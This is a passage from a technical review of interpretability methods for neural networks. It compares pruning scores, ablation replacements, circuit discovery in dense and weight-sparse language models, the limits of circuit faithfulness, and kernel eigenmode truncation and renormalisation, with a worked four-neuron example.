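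*Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* (Mele, Castagna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes pruning for efficiency from interpretability, where the question is whether individual neurons have identifiable roles. An engineer can retrain a pruned network so that the remaining weights compensate for the missing ones, but retraining changes the network that an interpreter set out to explain. An engineer also has to preserve everything users want from the network, and may be satisfied with removing half of it. Half of a large language model is still far too large to understand, so interpreters usually remove much more and preserve only one narrow behaviour.

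### Scores for choosing what to delete

The simplest relevance criterion is the size of a neuron's activation, for instance its mean square over a dataset. In the example, h4 has the lowest mean square, 0.01, so pruning by activation size deletes the trigger first.

Scoring neurons by weight magnitude requires no data. If the score is outgoing weight, h3 is pruned first because its weight to the output is zero. h3 and h4 have the same incoming weight of 1, so a score based on incoming weight can't distinguish h3, which has no effect on the output, from h4, which can change it by 10.

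In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), LeCun, Denker and Solla instead estimated how much a deletion would raise the loss, the quantity that training minimises. If each weight w_i changes by a small amount δ_i, the loss changes by approximately

sum over i of g_i δ_i + ½ × sum over i of H_ii δ_i² + sum over pairs of H_ij δ_i δ_j,

where g_i is the first derivative of the loss with respect to weight i, and the H terms are second derivatives. At the end of training the first derivatives should be close to zero, since otherwise training could still reduce the loss, so the first sum drops out. LeCun and colleagues also neglect the third sum, because a network with a million weights has about 500 billion pairs. Deleting weight i means changing it by −w_i, which leaves the score

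s_i = ½ H_ii w_i².

If the loss in the four-neuron example is the mean squared difference from the original output, its second derivative with respect to an outgoing weight is twice the neuron's mean square activation. The score is therefore the mean square activation times the square of the outgoing weight, which is 9 × 1/36 = 0.25 for h1 and 0.01 × 100 = 1 for h4.

An analyst can also measure the damage directly by ablation, which means running the network with one neuron's activation replaced by zero or another fixed value. Ablation needs no approximation, but it is slow for large networks because each neuron requires a separate run over the data.

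| Score | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | Deleted first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean square of activation | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0.01 | h4 |
| Size of incoming weight | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | h3 or h4 |
| Size of outgoing weight | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 | 10 | h3 |
| Optimal Brain Damage | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | h3 |
| Measured cost of setting the activation to zero | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | h3 |

The last two rows agree because the loss here is exactly quadratic in the outgoing weights. In a deep network they can differ a lot.

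In both rows, adding the values for two neurons can give the wrong error for deleting both. Deleting h1 or h2 alone raises the error by 0.25, which would suggest 0.5 for the pair, but deleting both removes a from the output and raises the error by 1. The missing 0.5 comes from the neglected cross term, since the second derivative for this pair is 2 × 9 = 18, and 18 × 1/6 × 1/6 = 0.5. Hassibi and Stork's later method, Optimal Brain Surgeon (1993), keeps the cross terms and readjusts the remaining weights after a deletion. In the example, it would double the weight of h1 after deleting h2, which adds no error and gives the same output as merging them. Pruning by Fisher information, which replaces the second derivatives with averages of squared gradients, belongs with the information-theoretic methods.

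### What to put in a deleted neuron's place

The next layer still expects a number from a deleted neuron, so the analyst has to supply one. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare several ways to do this:

- Zero ablation supplies 0.
- Mean ablation supplies the neuron's average activation over a dataset.
- Resample ablation supplies its activation on another input, drawn at random.
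- Counterfactual ablation supplies its activation on a matched input that lacks only the information under study.

Zero ablation and mean ablation measure different things. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on every input, and the next layer subtracts 4 to compensate. Zero ablation shifts the next layer's sum by 4, which may badly damage the output, while mean ablation changes nothing. Zero ablation measures what the network loses when the neuron is removed, which is what an engineer needs to know. Mean ablation is the better test of whether the neuron carries any information about the input.

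However, the mean can be a value that the activation never takes. Suppose an activation is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and later layers use only its square, which is always 1. Mean ablation sets the activation to 0, which changes the square to 0, so the neuron seems to matter even though its variation is irrelevant. Resampling sets the activation to −1 or +1, which correctly leaves the output unchanged.

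Resampling has a different problem. It replaces a neuron's activation with its value on another input, so the rest of the network receives specific information about the wrong input. In the four-neuron example, resampling h1 gives its contribution the wrong sign half the time. The error is 0.5, compared with 0.25 for zero or mean ablation. For h4, the error is 1.98, compared with 0.99 for mean ablation.

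Li and Janson call these two kinds of damage deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the component's information. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which can make the network treat an input like a different one or put it in a state that never occurred in training. To reduce spoofing, they propose optimal ablation, which replaces the activation with the constant a* that minimises the average loss relative to the original output. No other replacement that is independent of the input can give a lower average loss, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and its average loss can't be lower than that of the best constant in the mixture.

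They tested this on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, using a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the model should continue with "John". They ablated attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and whole blocks of ordinary neurons. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. So most of a typical component's apparent importance on this task under the other three methods came from the replacement value.

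Optimal ablation is a good way to measure how well a network could do without a component. It is less clearly suited to judging a whole set of deletions, because the analyst then fits thousands of constants to the task. Although these constants are the same for every input, they can encode information about the task, such as that the next word is always a name. Some of the performance may therefore come from the fitted constants rather than the remaining components.

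### Pruning down to one task

A circuit is a part of a network that is enough to produce one specific behaviour. Finding one by pruning involves four steps:

1. Choose a task and a set of inputs that represents it.
2. Choose a metric, such as the divergence between the original and pruned networks' predictions.
3. Remove components one after another, using one of the replacements above.
4. Stop when further removals would push the metric past a chosen tolerance.

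ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, prunes the connections between components in almost exactly this way. As Li and Janson describe it, the algorithm ablates each connection in turn and removes it if the loss rises by less than a threshold λ.

The same rule works on the neurons of the four-neuron example. With zero ablation and λ = 0.3, deleting h1 raises the error by 0.25, so the rule removes it. Deleting h2 would now raise the error from 0.25 to 1, an increase of 0.75, so h2 stays. Deleting h3 doesn't change the error, so the rule removes it. h4 stays, which leaves the circuit {h2, h4}. An analyst who computed all four scores at the start and deleted every neuron below 0.3 would have lost both h1 and h2, and with them all the network's information about a. But the sequential result depends on the order. If h2 is tested first, the circuit is {h1, h4}, and someone comparing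 the two circuits might wrongly conclude that a affects the output through only one particular neuron.

Testing connections one at a time is slow, so some methods use gradients to estimate all the effects at once. Others learn which components to keep by giving each one a coefficient between 0 (fully ablated) and 1 (fully kept), then adjusting all the coefficients together to reduce a combination of task loss and circuit size. Li and Janson developed a version of this method that found a circuit for the indirect object task with 385 connections, 52 per cent fewer than the smallest ACDC circuit with comparable loss.

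Their comparison also shows that a circuit's quality depends strongly on the ablation method. At 1,000 connections, the best circuits under optimal ablation had 62 per cent lower loss than the best under mean ablation, and 88 per cent lower than the best under resampling. Researchers had already worked out a circuit for this task by hand, which automated search could beat by 84 to 85 per cent with fewer connections under the older ablation methods, but by only 29 per cent at the same size under optimal ablation. A claim that a circuit explains most of a behaviour is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which ablation method the researchers used.

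### Training networks for pruning

The circuits above come from ordinary "dense" networks, in which almost every weight is nonzero and a neuron may have thousands of connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI instead trained language models whose circuits should be easier to isolate. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

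The models learned to predict Python code. To compare circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks that each require a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. Their pruning method attaches an on-off switch to every node. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the network's shared internal state. Switched-off nodes are fixed at their mean activation over the training data. Because an on-off switch has no useful gradient, the method uses a smooth approximation to learn which switches to turn off, minimising task loss and circuit size together. It then looks for the smallest number of nodes that reaches a loss of 0.15, or about 86 per cent probability on the correct answer.

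Averaged over the tasks, circuits from the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those from a dense model that predicted code about equally well. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact badly damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were in this sense necessary as well as sufficient.

Gao and colleagues chose mean ablation partly because counterfactual ablation can hide parts of a circuit. In one of their tasks, the model must track whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both inputs in a matched pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations between them leaves the name unchanged, and the test can't detect the part of the circuit that copies the name.

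The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One early neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction.

A second circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. If this is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list incorrectly. The unpruned model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's size, because pruning did nothing to ensure that the prediction would hold.

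Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues think it infeasible to train interpretable frontier models this way. Interpreting each circuit by hand also took a researcher about a day, even though the team had picked the tasks because they seemed simple.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, try to get similar benefits from existing models. They replace a weight matrix W with an approximation AB, the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each intermediate unit then reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, and the analyst prunes these units instead of neurons. The analyst can test a chosen set of units by setting all the others to their means, or by setting the chosen units to their means and keeping the rest. At equal accuracy before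 pruning, the method usually needed fewer connections than its main competitors to pass either test, and it used less than 1 per cent as much data as they did to build the replacement.

Yan and colleagues applied it to models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, but they replaced only one matrix there. The resulting circuits therefore describe what that matrix contributes while the rest of the network runs as before. GPT-2 Small was the only model in which they replaced all 48 attention and neuron-layer matrices, and they had to fine-tune the new values to stop approximation errors from accumulating.

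### Small circuits that misdescribe the network

A pruned network may perform a task in a different way from the original. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the sparse-training work on models trained on simple stories. The main result mostly replicated, with sparse models having smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss on two of three tasks. The circuits also looked interpretable.

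Drori then pruned a model for a nonsensical task. After a phrase such as "when Leo went home," the pruned network had to predict "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95 per cent accurate. The sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so circuit size provides some evidence of whether the original network performs the task. But 30 nodes is still small, and the circuit implements a rule that the original network almost certainly doesn't follow.

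The number of possible circuits makes this less surprising. There are about 10^57 ways to choose 30 nodes from 1,000, and the search selects for low task loss. A comment under the post suggests that the search can delete several important nodes whose effects happen to cancel. If deleting one node shifts the output by +5 on the task's inputs and deleting another shifts it by −5, deleting both leaves the output unchanged, although the network uses both. The comment recommends ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes, since this would break such a cancellation.

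Even on sensible tasks, pruning changed the roles of some nodes. In one circuit for classifying questions, Drori found a node that distinguished questions from statements in the pruned network but not in the original. This can happen because removing earlier nodes changes a surviving neuron's inputs, even though its weights stay the same. An analyst should therefore check a node's activations in the original network before naming it.

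Another test used sentences with two names, where the correct pronoun matches the first. All the sentences used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by using either the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second name's gender. On sentences with two names of the same gender, the original model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent, so it can't have relied on the opposite-gender rule. Of 100 pruning runs that differed only in their random starting point and data order, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those produced circuits that were almost always wrong on same-gender sentences.

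Drori's results show that low loss and small size are not enough evidence for a circuit, and Drori therefore blames the pruning algorithm rather than sparse training. The results don't show that the original OpenAI circuits are wrong, because Drori used zero ablation where Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. Zero ablation gave smaller circuits, but Drori says in hindsight that mean ablation may have been more faithful.

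### When effects do not add up

Ranking neurons by individual scores assumes that the effect of deleting several neurons is roughly the sum of the effects of deleting each one alone. This assumption already fails for the duplicates h1 and h2, and it can fail completely in networks with backup components.

In a simple example, a neuron m carries a non-negative input x with mean square 1. In the next layer, a backup neuron computes p = max(0, x − m), and the output is m + p. Normally m = x, so p is always zero and the output is x. If the analyst sets m to zero, p becomes x and the output is still x. Deleting only p also changes nothing, but deleting both neurons gives a mean squared error of 1. Each neuron therefore scores zero individually, although the output depends entirely on having one of them. If a pruning procedure deletes m first, it will keep p, and the resulting explanation will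 rely on a neuron that is never active in the intact network.

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues reported that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused a later layer to make up for part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the effect in several model families, but it was partial and varied greatly between inputs. The circuit identified by hand for indirect object identification also includes "backup" heads, which take over when the heads that normally copy the correct name fail.

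Some self-repair comes from normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's activations to a standard overall size. When pruning removes part of the signal, normalisation amplifies the rest. Drori tested this by fixing the rescaling factors at their original values during pruning, which made the circuits needed to reach a given loss much larger. Fixing the factors improved performance on same-gender sentences in one model but worsened it in a smaller model, so normalisation is only part of the problem.

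Deleting neurons can also reverse the effect of the remaining components. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, deleted 30 per cent of GPT-2's neurons, chosen by weight magnitude, without retraining. All 26 attention heads in the indirect object circuit remained, so the circuit would have seemed intact from a list of surviving components. But accuracy fell from 94.8 to 17.7 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between the two names, and the heads that normally copy the correct name now attended mostly to the other one.

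Accuracy then rose to 33.7 per cent with half the neurons removed and 42.2 per cent with 70 per cent removed, because further pruning weakened the misleading signal along with everything else. The model's general ability to predict text collapsed over the same range. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, rose from 11.5 in the original to 74.6, then 262, then 18,934.

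The result comes from one small model and one random seed. The explanation is also uncertain, because Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute the reversal to the loss of the largest neurons, but their stated method deletes the neurons with the smallest incoming weights.

### Rare inputs and average scores

Pruning also assumes that whatever matters will affect the score on the test data. In the 37 per cent of 100-input samples that miss the trigger, the measured effect of ablating h4 is zero, and so is its Optimal Brain Damage score, which uses the same data. About another 37 per cent of samples contain exactly one trigger, and in those the measured effect is 1. An analyst would need 459 inputs to reduce the chance of missing the trigger below 1 per cent, and would have to know how rare the trigger was to calculate that number.

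The choice of error measure matters even with plenty of data. Suppose an output counts as correct when it is within 0.4 of the original. Deleting h4 leaves 99 per cent of outputs correct, whereas deleting h1 leaves none correct, because every output is off by 0.5. Mean squared error reverses the ranking, since it is 1 after deleting h4 and only 0.25 after deleting h1. Someone who prunes by accuracy will therefore delete h4, the trigger neuron, and report almost no damage.

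*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker et al., 2019) reports this pattern in image classifiers. Pruned networks kept nearly the same overall accuracy, but the additional errors fell disproportionately on a small set of classes and images, often unusual ones. That work predates current language models, and later evidence extends it only in part. The pruned GPT-2 with the reversed circuit was less damaged, as measured by perplexity, than a version that had lost 30 per cent of its attention heads at random (74.6 against 140.1), but it was much less accurate on the indirect object task (17.7 per cent against 36.4). Its perplexity was still more than six times the original model's, so the overall measure did show serious damage, though not where the damage was.

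### Single neurons and single weights

Scoring neurons one at a time assumes that importance belongs to individual neurons. Superposition would undermine this assumption, and rotating the activation space would change every neuron's score. Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is in practice. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that individual neurons describe language models as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. Sparse circuits are easier to study, but a neuron in such a circuit may still have different roles on other inputs.

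Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined still smaller units, individual weights. They set one weight at a time to zero, recorded where in a large body of text the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. A rule passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75 per cent of the lost performance and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25 per cent.

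In two sparse models, 15.0 and 9.6 per cent of the nonzero weights passed reliably, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two dense models. Sparse training thus makes single weights easier to interpret, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no short rule that worked. The procedure is also useful for rare behaviour, because it looks for the contexts where a weight matters instead of starting from a task.

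Yu and colleagues reported in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024) that deleting one particular weight could destroy a large model's ability to produce sensible text. An ablation score would rank such a weight at the top for nearly any task. That doesn't make it a good explanation of any of those tasks, since the weight may only keep the activations in a range that later layers can handle. Drori suspected something similar of nodes that caused large losses when ablated but had dense activations with no apparent meaning.

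Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim drew weights at random from Pythia-70m, a dense language model with about 70 million parameters, and found none with a large effect on the loss, but their sample could easily have missed a handful of extreme weights.

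## Truncating kernel eigenmodes: keeping the strongest patterns

Rotating a layer's activation space changes every neuron's pruning score but preserves the inner product between the activation vectors of any two inputs. Spectral truncation therefore works with similarities between inputs instead of with neurons. It splits these similarities into independent patterns over the inputs, ranks the patterns by strength and discards the weak ones. The scale parameter is k, the number of patterns kept, and the relevance criterion is strength.

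### Kernels and eigenmodes

A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that gives the similarity of two inputs, x and x′, as the network treats them. Over a dataset of N inputs, its values form an N × N table. An eigenfunction of the kernel is a pattern φ over the inputs that satisfies

average over x′ of K(x, x′) φ(x′) = λ φ(x),

where the average runs over the data and the number λ is the eigenvalue. In other words, suppose every input has a score φ. If we replace each input's score with an average of all the scores, weighted by similarity to that input, we get the original scores back, multiplied by λ. By convention φ² averages 1, and the product of two different eigenfunctions averages 0. The kernel is then a sum

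K(x, x′) = λ1 φ1(x) φ1(x′) + λ2 φ2(x) φ2(x′) + …,

with the largest eigenvalue first. An eigenmode is an eigenfunction together with its eigenvalue. On a finite dataset, an eigenfunction is just a list of N numbers, so an analyst can look up which inputs score highest on it, as one would for a neuron.

Under this definition, a pattern's strength depends on the data as well as the network. If a pattern occurs on twice as many inputs, its eigenvalue roughly doubles, even though the network is the same.

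### Three kernels for one network

The activation kernel of a layer is the inner product of two lists of activations:

K(x, x′) = h1(x) h1(x′) + … + hn(x) hn(x′).

It has at most n nonzero eigenvalues, which are the ones that principal component analysis would find without subtracting the mean activations first.

The Gaussian-process kernel describes a wide network before training, when its weights are random. The network's output on any input is then the sum of many small random contributions, so the outputs are almost Gaussian over random draws of the weights. The kernel is the average of f(x) f(x′) over those draws, where f(x) is the output on input x. It depends on the architecture and on how the weights are initialised, so it can't be used to find out what a particular network has learned.

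The empirical tangent kernel compares two inputs by the gradients of the output with respect to the parameters:

K(x, x′) = sum over parameters w of ∂f(x)/∂w × ∂f(x′)/∂w.

Suppose the output on x′ is too low by e, and we take one small gradient step of size s to correct it. Each parameter w changes by s × e × ∂f(x′)/∂w, so the output on x changes by about s × e × K(x, x′). The kernel measures how much training on one input changes the output on another. "Empirical" means the analyst computes it from the actual weights of one network, usually after training.

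If only the readout weights (those into the output) count as parameters, the derivative of the output with respect to each weight is the activation of the neuron it multiplies. The tangent kernel then equals the activation kernel of the last hidden layer.

### Keeping the top k modes

If the eigenfunctions span the output, it is a sum of them,

f(x) = c1 φ1(x) + c2 φ2(x) + …,

where c_k is the average of f(x) φ_k(x). Truncation keeps the first k terms. The mean squared error is the sum of the squares of the discarded coefficients, and the eigenvalues don't appear in it.

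In the four-neuron example, with readout weights as the only parameters, the kernel is

K(x, x′) = 9aa′ + 9aa′ + bb′ + rr′ = 18aa′ + bb′ + rr′.

The patterns a, b and r are its eigenfunctions, except that r has to become 10r for its square to average 1.

| Eigenfunction | Eigenvalue | Share of total | Coefficient in y | Share of y's mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 18 | 94.69% | 1 | 50% |
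| b | 1 | 5.26% | 0 | 0% |
| 10r | 0.01 | 0.05% | 1 | 50% |

Four neurons give only three modes because the duplicates h1 and h2 combine into one pattern, which solves a problem that pruning had with duplicates. The top two modes hold 99.95 per cent of the total, which most analysts would consider enough, but the second contributes nothing to the output, and discarding the third removes half of the output's mean square. The truncated output is just a, which is wrong by 10 whenever the trigger appears.

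The reason is that a mode's effect on the output has two factors. If u_k is the readout weight along the direction in activation space that belongs to mode k, then

c_k² = λ_k × u_k².

For the trigger this is 0.01 × 100 = 1, and for a it is 18 × 1/18 = 1. A mode with a small eigenvalue is unimportant only if the readout doesn't amplify it. The formula also implies that, after truncation to k modes, the mean squared error is at most the next eigenvalue times the sum of the squared readout weights. In the example this bound is 0.01 × 100.06 ≈ 1.00, almost exactly the true error. Truncation is therefore safest when the readout weights are small, which is one reason to expect better results from networks trained with a penalty on large weights.

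### Gaps in the spectrum

Greenspan and colleagues count sudden drops between successive eigenvalues among the signs that a network treats many directions as small fluctuations. However, a cutoff at the largest drop can remove a pattern the output depends on. In the example, the first eigenvalue is 18 times the second, and the second is 100 times the third. The larger drop falls just above the trigger, so a cutoff there would remove the trigger and destroy half the output.

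A gap does have a solid mathematical benefit, which is stability. If two eigenvalues are far apart, a small change in the data hardly affects their eigenfunctions. If they are nearly equal, the same change can mix the two eigenfunctions thoroughly, and neither one means much by itself. The example shows this once the input weights also count as parameters:

| Parameters in the tangent kernel | Eigenvalue of a | Eigenvalue of b | Eigenvalue of 10r |
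|---|---|---|---|
| Readout weights | 18 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Readout weights and the four nonzero input weights | 18.06 | 1 | 1.01 |
| Readout weights and all twelve possible input weights | 118.06 | 101.06 | 1.01 |

In the second row the trigger rises just above b, because its large readout weight now enters the gradients. But in a sample of 100 inputs with exactly one trigger, b and r have a correlation of magnitude 0.1, which is enough to make the second and third modes nearly equal mixtures of the two. In the third row b is far ahead again, because of weights that are all zero in the actual network. The output is the same function in every row, so an analyst has to decide which parameters to include before comparing eigenvalues, and the method offers no obvious way to choose.

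### Why strong modes can stand for what a network learned

The best argument for ranking by eigenvalue comes from kernel regression, which fits a function to data using a fixed kernel. When gradient descent minimizes half the mean squared error with a small step size s, each step multiplies the remaining error in mode k by 1 − sλ_k. The error therefore shrinks fastest in the modes with the largest eigenvalues.

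Suppose we reset the readout weights of the four-neuron network to zero and train them to reproduce y, with s = 0.05. The first step removes nine-tenths of the error in a. Each step multiplies the error in the trigger mode by 0.9995, so it takes about 1,400 steps to halve. If training stops after 100 steps, the network has learned a completely but only about 5 per cent of the trigger's effect.

Noise in the training data adds a second limit. Howard, Jefferson and colleagues (2024), in *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*, use the result that, with P training examples on average and noise of variance σ², regression recovers the fraction

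λ_k / (λ_k + σ²/P)

of the true coefficient. This is exact when P and σ² are both large and their ratio is fixed. The variance σ² is also called the ridge parameter, and it sets how much mismatch with the training data the fit will tolerate. A mode with λ_k equal to σ²/P is half learned, and a mode far below that is hardly learned at all.

With σ² = 1, for example, ten training examples recover 99 per cent of a but only 9 per cent of the trigger. A hundred examples recover half of the trigger, and 10,000 recover 99 per cent. This makes sense, since ten random inputs will usually contain no trigger.

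The argument supports a cutoff of σ²/P rather than a percentage of the total. The four-neuron network computes the trigger's full effect, so if it had learned this way, the cutoff during training must have been well below 0.01. Truncating at 99.95 per cent would then remove a mode that the theory classes as learned. But an analyst of a finished network seldom knows the right value of σ². The argument also shows only that modes below the cutoff contribute little, not that modes above it contribute anything. Regression can easily learn b, for example, and will correctly learn that its coefficient is zero.

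### Averaging over the unlearned modes

Howard and colleagues go beyond discarding the weak modes and calculate how those modes affect the rest. This is renormalisation in Wilson's sense, with eigenmodes in place of waves. The argument runs as follows:

1. Start with the outputs of a wide random network. The coefficient of mode k has mean zero and variance λ_k before any training.
2. Add the training data, which penalise the squared difference between output and target at each example, and average over all the training sets that one might have drawn.
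3. Split the modes at a cutoff. The two sets interact, because the error at each example is the sum of the errors in all modes, and squaring that sum produces cross terms.
4. Average over a thin layer of the weakest modes, whose eigenvalues add up to δc, much less than σ². If their values across inputs are roughly Gaussian, they act on the other modes like extra noise of variance δc.
5. The equations for the remaining modes then keep their form, with σ² + δc in place of σ².
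6. Repeat until the next mode in line is learnable. The final ridge parameter is σ² plus the sum of all the eigenvalues removed.

Suppose σ² is 0.5, there are 100 examples, and the kernel has 10,000 weak modes with an eigenvalue of 0.0001 each. These eigenvalues sum to 1, so averaging over the weak modes raises the ridge parameter to 1.5 and the cutoff from 0.005 to 0.015. A mode with eigenvalue 0.01 is then 40 per cent learned, whereas simply deleting the weak modes would give 67 per cent. The weak modes matter only collectively, and the ridge parameter has to change to account for them, much as the strength K between spins had to become K′ after thinning the chain.

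This procedure also gives a stopping point when the spectrum has no gap. In many real datasets the eigenvalues fall smoothly as a power law, with λ_k proportional to k^−(1+α) and α > 0. If the original noise is zero, the eigenvalues beyond the kth sum to about k^−α/α. Dividing this sum by P, the number of training examples, and setting it equal to λ_k gives k = αP, so the number of learnable modes grows in proportion to P. Howard and colleagues present this as a heuristic estimate, because it applies the approximation at the edge of its valid range.

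The Gaussian assumption in step 4 is the main problem for interpretation. When the weak and strong patterns depend on each other, the calculated ridge parameter varies between inputs, so the discarded detail counts as more noise for some inputs than for others. Howard and colleagues treat only mild departures from the Gaussian case and exclude distributions in which extreme values are common. The trigger pattern 10r is far from Gaussian, since it is 0 on 99 per cent of inputs and 10 on the rest. Averaging over it would treat the error from discarding it as spread evenly across all inputs, although the error falls on only 1 per cent of them.

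### Lazy training and feature learning

All of this assumes a fixed kernel, which is accurate for lazy training, where the weights move so little that the gradients, and hence the tangent kernel, stay nearly constant. Very wide networks with suitably scaled weights train this way. In feature learning, the weights move far enough to change the gradients and therefore the kernel.

A network with two weights, v and w, can train lazily or change its tangent kernel substantially, depending on where the weights start. Suppose the output is v × w × x minus that product's starting value, and the target is x. The tangent kernel is then (v² + w²) x x′. If both weights start at 10, training is lazy because they only need to reach about 10.05, and the factor v² + w² rises from 200 to 202. If both start at 0.1, they have to grow to about 1, and the factor rises about a hundredfold, from 0.02 to about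 2.

In the lazy case, a pattern's eigenvalue determines how quickly the network learns it, whereas in the second case the final eigenvalue is large because the network has learned the pattern. This could help with interpretation, since the trained network's kernel might reflect what the network learned. But the derivation that links eigenvalue to relevance no longer applies, because it assumes a kernel that never changes. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the leading modes match learned features.

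### Matching eigenmodes to known features

*Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) tests this directly on networks that are not lazy. The method computes the leading eigenvectors of the neural tangent kernel (NTK) over a dataset and compares them with features that the researcher has specified by other means. For a single eigenvector, the score is the absolute cosine similarity with the feature's values on the same inputs. For a group of eigenvectors, it is the sum of squared inner products between the two sets of directions, which equals the dimension of the feature space when the match is perfect. Lin and two of Howard's co-authors, Jefferson and Maiti, also belong to the group behind the position paper of Greenspan and colleagues.

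A network with several outputs has a kernel for every pair of outputs. One can study each output's own kernel, or combine the kernels for all pairs into one large block matrix. One can also compute a kernel from the gradients for a single layer's weights, to find out where in the network a feature arises.

The first version of Lin's paper included a toy model of superposition, which the 2026 revision leaves out. The earlier example of three features in two neurons shows why the tangent kernel might help with superposition. With one feature present at a time, the activation kernel has only two nonzero eigenvalues, so its modes can't represent three features separately. But output A is nonzero only when its reading is positive, which happens only when feature A is present. The gradient of that output with respect to its readout weights is therefore zero on B and C, so its tangent kernel has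 only one nonzero eigenvalue, whose eigenvector picks out A. The kernels of the other two outputs similarly pick out B and C. This is a favourable case, because each output already corresponds to one feature.

The first of Lin's current experiments uses addition modulo 29, where sums wrap around to 0 after 28. The network has one hidden layer of 512 neurons and receives two numbers, a and b. After memorising its training examples, it suddenly begins to answer new ones correctly, which is known as grokking. Earlier research had worked out that the first layer computes sines and cosines of a and of b at 14 frequencies, and the second combines them into sines and cosines of a + b and a − b. This gives four families of patterns, for a, b, a + b and a − b, each with 28 patterns because there is a sine and a cosine at every frequency.

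The eigenvalues form two plateaus, each followed by a sharp drop. Each plateau has 56 modes, exactly the size of two families. The first plateau scored 27.54 out of 28 against the family for a, and the second scored 26.53 against the family for a + b. Random directions scored about 1.8.

However, the first plateau exists before training. Its patterns come from how the network encodes its inputs, which makes two examples similar only if they share a or b. The second plateau is better evidence of learning, because its overlap with the sums starts small and grows fastest near the start of grokking.

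The experiment also shows that truncation can fail badly. The correct answer depends only on a + b and has zero correlation with patterns in a alone or b alone, so keeping only the 56 strongest modes would preserve almost nothing of the output except a constant. The a and b patterns are still part of the algorithm, and we need them to reconstruct its steps. To preserve the output, we need the weaker plateau instead, and only half of it, because the patterns in a − b cancel out.

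Lin repeated the test on a one-layer transformer, which solves the same problem with only a few frequencies that vary from run to run. The main run used two. In that run, the leading five eigenvectors of each layer's kernel scored between 3.86 and 3.97 out of 4 against one of the expected families, compared with 0.16 or less for random directions. Four more runs gave weaker results. The next group of modes in the neuron layer's output weights, which had scored 3.94 out of 4 for a + b in the main run, captured 54, 43, 68 and 38 per cent of the corresponding family. Choosing five eigenvectors also relied on knowing the number of frequencies, which an analyst of an unfamiliar network wouldn't know.

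Lin shows that the tangent kernel for the final layer's weights equals the activation kernel of the layer before, as in the four-neuron example. The good scores at the final layer therefore count equally in favor of activation kernels. The two methods can differ more in earlier layers, where the gradients also depend on what later layers do with the activations.

The 2026 revision adds a pretrained language model, Gemma-3-270M. Lin took 1,024 passages of 64 tokens from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and labelled each by the grammar of the word the model predicted next. For each of the 18 layers, Lin computed the top 25 eigenmodes of the kernel for one weight matrix and, for comparison, the top 25 principal components of the activations. For each grammatical feature, Lin chose the best mode using half the passages and tested it on the other half.

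The score is the chance that a random passage with the feature ranks above a random passage without it, so guessing gives 0.5. In the main run, the tangent kernel scored higher on 13 of 14 features, including nouns (0.994 against 0.964) and plurals (0.799 against 0.718), but lower on third-person words (0.841 against 0.859). Its average advantage in that run was a modest 0.03. Over all four samples of passages, it scored higher in 49 of 55 comparisons.

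The setup may slightly favour the tangent kernel, because the labels describe the model's own predictions and the kernel consists of gradients of those predictions. Labels describing the preceding text would be a harder test. Lin also points out that the model is small, the stories are simple and the results are correlational, since no experiment altered an eigenmode to see how the model's behaviour changed. Lin did not run any of the networks with only the leading modes. The work is good evidence that strong modes can be meaningful, but it doesn't establish whether an analyst can safely ignore the weak ones.

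### Weak modes that matter

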